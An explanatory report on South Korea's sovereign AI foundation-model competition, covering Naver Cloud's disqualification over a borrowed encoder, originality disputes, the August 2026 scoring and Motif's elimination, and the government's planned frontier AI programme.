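The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud on 15 January. Its second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said Naver's own technical report described using the weights of existing open models unchanged in its video and audio encoders. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026), a translated transcript of the briefing, records that Naver had not asked beforehand whether this was acceptable. Naver told officials only after the evaluation had ended that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one was a small part of the model.

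The ministry gave two versions of the requirement. At the briefing, officials objected that the encoder was "frozen", meaning Naver had attached it without updating its weights. In a written statement, the ministry said the minimum was to initialise the weights and then train them. A team that took Qwen's encoder and trained it further would meet only the first version.

The distinction mattered because Naver said it had done some additional training. An untouched copy would match the original exactly, so a similarity of 99.51 percent is consistent with Naver's statement. The same figure could also come from comparing Naver's encoder with a slightly different version of Qwen's. Either way, most of what Naver's encoder had learned came from Alibaba.

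The rule also put the more ambitious entry at a disadvantage. Naver Cloud was the only team to present an omni model, while the three teams that advanced had text-only models and so did not have to train or borrow a vision encoder. Naver could have applied again with its own encoder, but it accepted the decision and declined to rejoin the competition.

### SK Telecom and DeepSeek

SK Telecom faced an accusation that the inference code for A.X K1 resembled DeepSeek's. According to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's news page, SK Telecom replied that it had developed the core of the model independently. As with Upstage, similar inference code would not show that the company had copied any weights.

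After checking the technical reports, the ministry also found that all the teams except Naver Cloud had designed and trained their models themselves. Evaluators criticised how SK Telecom and Upstage cited their references, but broadly agreed that this was an ethical shortcoming and not a reason to fail either team.

SK Telecom published its technical report on 7 January, during the disputes. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* credits DeepSeek for latent attention and Google's Gemma for inspiring its double normalisation. It also cites results from Kimi, another Chinese model, as an influence on the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens. A.X K1 therefore openly borrowed much of its architecture, which the rule allowed.

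The evidence that SK Telecom trained A.X K1's weights itself comes mainly from the company's detailed account of the training run and the ministry's review, because the published error curves are not A.X K1's. The weights are public, though, so anyone with enough storage can compare them with an earlier model's, using the method used to clear Solar Open.

SK Telecom also used a mix of open models and its own to write some of A.X K1's training text, partly to extract knowledge stored in these "teacher" models. Upstage used synthetic text too. With this method, a new model learns partly from another developer's model without copying its weights. The ministry required teams to develop their own data, and it passed both companies' models.

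Before the competition, SK Telecom had reportedly built A.X 4.0 on Qwen, while it presented A.X 3.1 as trained from scratch. A model built on Qwen would not have qualified, however well it performed in Korean. SK Telecom's later work on Sparse Gated Attention for A.X K2 strengthened its claim to original design.

### The other teams and the second evaluation

LG AI Research and NC AI faced a more general criticism. An unnamed industry representative told the Asia Business Daily that all five first-round teams appeared to have started from Chinese architectures, and that some had changed them little. The representative credited LG with substantial optimisation and new combinations of components, but did not consider its model entirely original. The representative did not allege that LG or NC AI had copied weights.

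Motif Technologies promoted its originality when it applied for the vacant place, but its attention mechanism is a variation on latent attention. Solar Open 2 also builds on outside work, using linear attention that came from Kimi's developer.

Teams began the second round without the clearer rules they had asked for. The ministry had promised to vary scores according to how much of the training a team did itself. After development had begun, Digital Today reported that detailed criteria were still missing and that companies were unsure whether their partners' technology would comply. The ministry later said it had settled the evaluation plan after several consultations with the four teams, and that none of them had objected to the final version (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*).

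In August, ten outside experts checked whether each model met the minimum standard of originality and scored the teams' technology and plans. The ministry had raised the points tied to originality and practical use from 10 to 15, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026). The experts worked from documents the teams submitted and a question-and-answer session, so the check relied heavily on the developers' own records. Motif was eliminated on its total score, and no team was disqualified over originality.

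K-EXAONE 2.0 and Solar Open 2 each carried over weights from their predecessors. Read literally, a requirement to initialise all the weights randomly would exclude both. But the ministry's stated objection was to free-riding on "someone else's training experience", and these teams had reused their own.

### Does sovereignty require originality?

Supporters of a strict rule cite control first, because the project was meant to reduce dependence on foreign companies. One technology expert told Lee that a change to Qwen's licence could put the maintenance of Naver's model in doubt. This risk is easy to overstate, because permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable. A developer that changes its terms can restrict later versions but not copies that others already hold.

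The stronger argument is that teams need the skill to train their own models. A downloaded encoder will keep working, but it will become outdated, and a team that cannot train a replacement has to wait for Alibaba's next release. Kan and colleagues argue in SemiAnalysis that owners fully remove the risk of dependence only by pretraining a model themselves and running it on their own GPUs. If the competition accepted borrowed weights, judges would also have trouble telling which teams could train a model and which had chosen a good one to adapt.

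Opponents reply that retraining every component uses scarce chips to reproduce what is already free. Some people at start-ups fear that Korea will fall behind if the government equates sovereignty with making every part at home. Lee Jae-hui, a computer scientist at Seoul National University, told the Asia Business Daily that competitors routinely learn from and imitate one another, and that too much emphasis on independence was unreasonable. Yoo (2026) observed in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the Upstage dispute also revived the question of whether the state should fund homegrown models at all.

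The seriousness of borrowing a component depends largely on whether the team could replace it. Naver Cloud had its own vision technology and said it could switch, so it probably did not depend heavily on Alibaba. Disqualification was a severe penalty for this, and the graded scoring that the ministry promised afterwards would have been more suitable. The ministry still had good reason to enforce a minimum standard, since the other teams had trained everything they submitted.

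Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, said public trust in the project depends on teams disclosing how they designed and trained their models and where the components came from. Disclosure would have prevented much of the January dispute, because Upstage's critics could have checked its training records before making an accusation, and Naver could have asked about its encoder before submitting the model. Disclosure would not settle how much borrowing to allow.

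## How did the teams score, and what do the scores show?

SK Telecom came first in the second official evaluation, in August 2026, with 70.6 points out of 100. It led Upstage by only 0.7 points, and its model, A.X K2, scored below the four-team average on the evaluation's one international benchmark. LG AI Research had won the first evaluation in January.

### The January evaluation

Part of the January score came from a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) created by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body. SK Telecom says A.X K1 scored 9.2 out of 10 on it and tied for first with LG's K-EXAONE. NC AI left the competition because it finished last overall, and Naver Cloud left because it failed the originality check.

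The ministry published only the best team and its score in each category. NC AI's marks stayed private, so outsiders could not tell whether it had lost points on the tests or with the judges.

Officials then revised the scoring to give more points for originality and practical use, and added a panel of ordinary citizens. Ryu, the second vice minister, said the project had been chasing a "moving target" from the start, as 이 (2026) reported in *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*. In Ryu's view, the goals and methods had to change as the technology did.

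### The August evaluation

In August, benchmarks counted for 40 points, outside experts for 35 and users for 25. 최, 안 and 서 (2026) reported the full results in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
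| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), an international composite of tests, counted for 25 of the benchmark score's 40 points. It covers agent tasks, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability, mostly in English. The NIA benchmark counted for the other 15 points and by then covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions.

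Three of the ten experts came from industry, five from universities and two from research institutes. They awarded up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for wider impact and contribution. Much of the experts' score therefore depended on what a team planned to do with its model.

서 reported that two groups of users took part in the evaluation. The heads of 49 AI start-ups awarded up to 15 points, and members of the public awarded up to 10 more. The ministry selected 200 members of the public at random, within quotas for sex and age, and 185 of them completed the evaluation.

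### Where SK Telecom gained its lead

SK Telecom scored highest on the NIA benchmark, with 13.4 points out of 15, and in the start-up heads' evaluation, with 11.6 out of 15. Subtracting its NIA score from its benchmark total leaves 8.8 points out of 25 for the AAII, below the four-team mean of 9.48. Motif had the highest AAII score, 11.9.

The ministry appears to have divided the original index score by four. Motif 3 scored 47.4 on the index, according to 유, and a quarter of that is about 11.9. By the same conversion, A.X K2 scored about 35. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31.

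The teams' scores on the NIA benchmark were close. Motif's score works out at 12.7, and the published mean of 13.05 implies that LG and Upstage both scored between Motif and SK Telecom. SK Telecom therefore came first by at most 0.7 points over any rival, while Motif beat it by 3.1 points on the AAII.

Experts and users gave SK Telecom and LG the same combined score of 48.4 points, so SK Telecom's lead over LG came entirely from benchmarks. Most of that lead came from the AAII, where LG did even worse than SK Telecom. SK Telecom scored half a point lower than Upstage on benchmarks, but 0.2 points higher with experts and one point higher with users.

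Such small margins are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Suppose that the start-up heads' marks for a model had a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of 49 marks would then have a standard error of

2 / √49 ≈ 0.3 points

The start-up heads also scored SK Telecom 0.3 points above LG, 11.6 to 11.3. Their score for Motif is not listed separately, but the published averages and top scores put it between 7.6 and 8.7, about 3 points or more behind SK Telecom. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

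### Would different weights have saved Motif?

Motif won the largest share of the benchmark points and the smallest share of the points from experts and users, so its position depended on how much benchmarks counted. Let *w* be the weight of the benchmarks, *b* the share of benchmark points a team won, and *j* its share of the 60 points from experts and users. If experts and users keep their 35-to-25 ratio, a team's total is

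Total = 100 × [*w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × *j*]

| Team | *b* | *j* |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 0.555 | 0.807 |
| Upstage | 0.568 | 0.787 |
| LG AI Research | 0.515 | 0.807 |
| Motif Technologies | 0.615 | 0.687 |

Motif leads LG by 0.10 on benchmarks and trails it by 0.12 with the judges. The two teams tie when

0.10 × *w* = 0.12 × (1 − *w*)

which gives *w* = 0.12 / 0.22, or about 55 percent. Above that weight, LG would have finished last and Motif would have stayed in. Motif passes SK Telecom at about 67 percent and Upstage at about 68 percent. SK Telecom's first place was less secure, since Upstage overtakes it at about 62 percent.

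The actual weight was 40 percent, so a small adjustment would not have changed who was eliminated. Dropping the NIA benchmark would not have changed that either. If the AAII had supplied all 40 benchmark points, Motif would have scored about 60.2 in total and LG about 60.8.

### The dispute over Motif's elimination

The ministry eliminated Motif, the team with the best score on the international index. Officials praised Motif 3 as the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China, and credited the team with developing its own architecture, tokenizer and training software. Critics asked why a project meant to produce a world-class model would drop the team.

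Ryu replied that Motif's benchmark results were outstanding but its model had rated lower on usability, which carried considerable weight (정, 2026, *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*).

이, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defended the decision in the column *독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는* (2026). The AAII does not directly test Korean law, administration or culture, and it does not measure how a model handles many simultaneous users or what it costs to complete a task. Developers can also tune a model to a well-known benchmark without making it more useful. 이 did not accuse Motif of this, and the government said it had found no such tuning.

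The column also argued that the three surviving teams had clearer routes from a model to a working service. That is a reasonable criterion for a national project, but it favours established companies. SK Telecom already runs services for millions of customers, whereas Motif was a start-up little more than a year old. The low marks from the start-up heads are harder to attribute to Motif's size, because the ministry had chosen those heads as users of AI, not as judges of business plans.

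안 (2026), another columnist, argued in *독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것* that eliminating any of the four teams would have caused an uproar, because the government had never properly defined what kind of project it was running. The scoring supports this criticism, since it combined a test of frontier ability with judgements about industrial use, and Motif was strong in one and weak in the other.

The way the ministry released the scores made the dispute worse. On 18 August it announced which teams had advanced, but gave only average scores and the gaps between first and fourth place. Ryu called the gaps very small, according to 안 (2026) in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"*, although the gap in the user scores was 5 points out of 25. Two days later the ministry named the top team in each category. It published every team's scores only on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other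 teams agreed.

After learning that the benchmark leader had lost, the public waited nine days to find out by how much. The ministry said it had limited disclosure because the project aimed to help Korean AI companies grow, and low scores could harm them. It also repeated that no team had objected to the criteria beforehand, which is a good answer to complaints about the weights but does not justify the delay.

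Some of the other participants complained that Motif was attacking the evaluation without answering doubts about its own model, as 장, 김 and 이 (2026) reported in *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*. The state agency handling Motif's formal objection rejected it in September. The ministry said it would explain the reasons to Motif separately, according to 김 (2026) in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*.

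### How SK Telecom's own claims compare

Before the August evaluation, SK Telecom presented A.X K2 as equal to the best open models in the world. 이데일리's *SKT A.X K2, 수학·한국어 中모델 앞서…독자 모델 경쟁력 입증(종합)* (2026) reported that A.X K2 had beaten comparable models from DeepSeek and Kimi in mathematics and Korean.

SK Telecom's first place in the NIA benchmark fits the claim, because mathematics and Korean are two of the benchmark's seven fields. But the Chinese models did not take part, so the result cannot confirm that A.X K2 beats them. A.X K2 scored about 12 points below Motif 3 on the AAII, which suggests that it is weaker at agent tasks, coding or scientific reasoning, but the composite score alone does not show which.

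SK Telecom had been similarly selective with A.X K1. It compared the model with DeepSeek-V3.1 on one mathematics test, AIME25, and one coding test, LiveCodeBench, and reported comparable or better results. Developers advertise the tests on which their models do well, so the AAII is more useful for comparing the Korean teams. It scores all four models on the same tests, which none of the companies chose.

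### What the evaluation showed about safety

Safety made up a small part of the August total, about 2 of the 100 points if the seven fields of the NIA benchmark counted equally. With that weighting, a model could have lost half of its safety points and still scored 13.9 out of 15 on the benchmark, more than SK Telecom's winning score.

The ministry's published results combine all seven fields, so SK Telecom's 13.4 does not show how often A.X K2 gives dangerous instructions or how easily users can get around its refusals. LG included safety and reliability in its strategy for K-EXAONE 2.0, but that does not show how safe the model is. Separate safety scores would matter especially for these models because anyone can download the weights and retrain them to refuse less.

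### The frontier AI programme

The August scores also showed that most of the teams were far from the project's original target, which was 95 percent of the world's best model's score on the AAII. A.X K2 scored about three-quarters as high as Motif 3 on the index, so it would have missed the target even if Motif 3 had been the world's best model.

By then the government was already planning something larger. Ryu said the review began in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Over the next two months, companies and experts told the ministry that competition had moved to a different level. Officials concluded that about 1,000 GPUs per team would not be enough. They also heard that the elimination format spread resources too thinly.

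The result is a separate frontier AI programme, which Nam (2026) described in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The government plans to invest about 4.7 trillion won and wants private investors to put in matching funds. 서 (2026) gave a breakdown of the spending in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*:

- 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation
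- 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data
- 25 billion won for training specialists

These items add up to 4.675 trillion won, which probably explains why some reports give 4.6 trillion and others 4.7 trillion.

| | Existing project | Frontier programme |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Elimination rounds | Separate open call |
| GPUs | About 1,000 B200s per team | About 10,000 of the Vera Rubin generation |
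| State support | GPUs and data | Equity investment |
| Performance target | 95 percent of leading recent models | Close to China's best open models, with details undecided |

Officials insist that the new frontier programme does not replace the existing project. Bae, the science minister, says the project will spread AI through industry and public services, while the new programme will tackle harder scientific problems and cyber threats. SK Telecom already has a role in widening the use of Korean models. In August the government chose it, Kakao and KT to lead three consortia that will offer AI chatbots and agents to the public.

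The two programmes differ much more in money and organisation than in the performance they are aiming for. Ryu thinks it is unrealistic to match the richest American companies and hopes instead to come close to China's best open models. Bae wants the existing project to approach the open-weight models used around the world, and many of the strongest of those are Chinese.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, said companies and public bodies would probably choose a successful frontier model over the project's models, and questioned the need to continue both programmes. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to define its goal first and avoid paying twice for the same data. Their criticism is persuasive if the frontier programme succeeds. Until then, the existing project at least provides models that organisations can use.

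The ministry had considered giving the frontier work to the project's two finalists. Bae told a parliamentary audit on 23 October that officials dropped the idea because providing more than 10,000 GPUs could look like favouritism (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). They chose an open call instead and switched from grants to equity investment.

This did not satisfy Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, who put the total at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors. Park warned that a company with so much capital could gain a monopoly, and that the government might pressure businesses to invest. Park also objected that the ministry had not produced a document showing how it had approved the plan. Bae said the ministry had handed over all its official records, but acknowledged that it had not taken minutes at every meeting.

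### The third stage and the call for bids

The third round began in September 2026 and runs until the end of January 2027, with the final evaluation due in mid-February. In October the ministry was still discussing the criteria with SK Telecom, LG and Upstage, including problems that critics raised in the second round. Ryu planned to have each team confirm in writing that it understood the final rules. That should prevent arguments about what the teams agreed to, but it would be fairer to settle the rules before they start work.

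In January, SK Telecom said that its second-round work would add the ability to read images and greatly expand the training data, with voice and video to follow in the second half of the year. But A.X K2 handles only text, and SK Telecom trained it on somewhat fewer tokens than A.X K1.

The two finalists will not automatically join the frontier programme. The ministry is considering giving them an advantage in the selection, but says companies outside the project must also have a fair chance. At the October briefing, Ryu left open how the government would support the finalists in 2027, according to 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. The ministry issued a clarification that night, promising to continue the support it had originally planned.

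On 2 December the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget. It includes 4.6 trillion won for the GPUs, data and specialists needed to start work on a top-level Korean model, according to ZDNet Korea's *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (2026). The ministry had said it would call for bids as soon as the budget passed and choose recipients as early as February. One of the project's expert judges criticised this timetable in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* by 이 (2026). Companies would have to consider bidding for the new programme before they knew the result of the old one.

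Reactions to the budget focused on who would benefit. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, urged the state to become the first customer for Korean AI services and to reserve some of its GPUs for smaller companies and university laboratories (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). Park Ji-hwan, head of the software company ThinkforBL, warned against distributing the money too unevenly.
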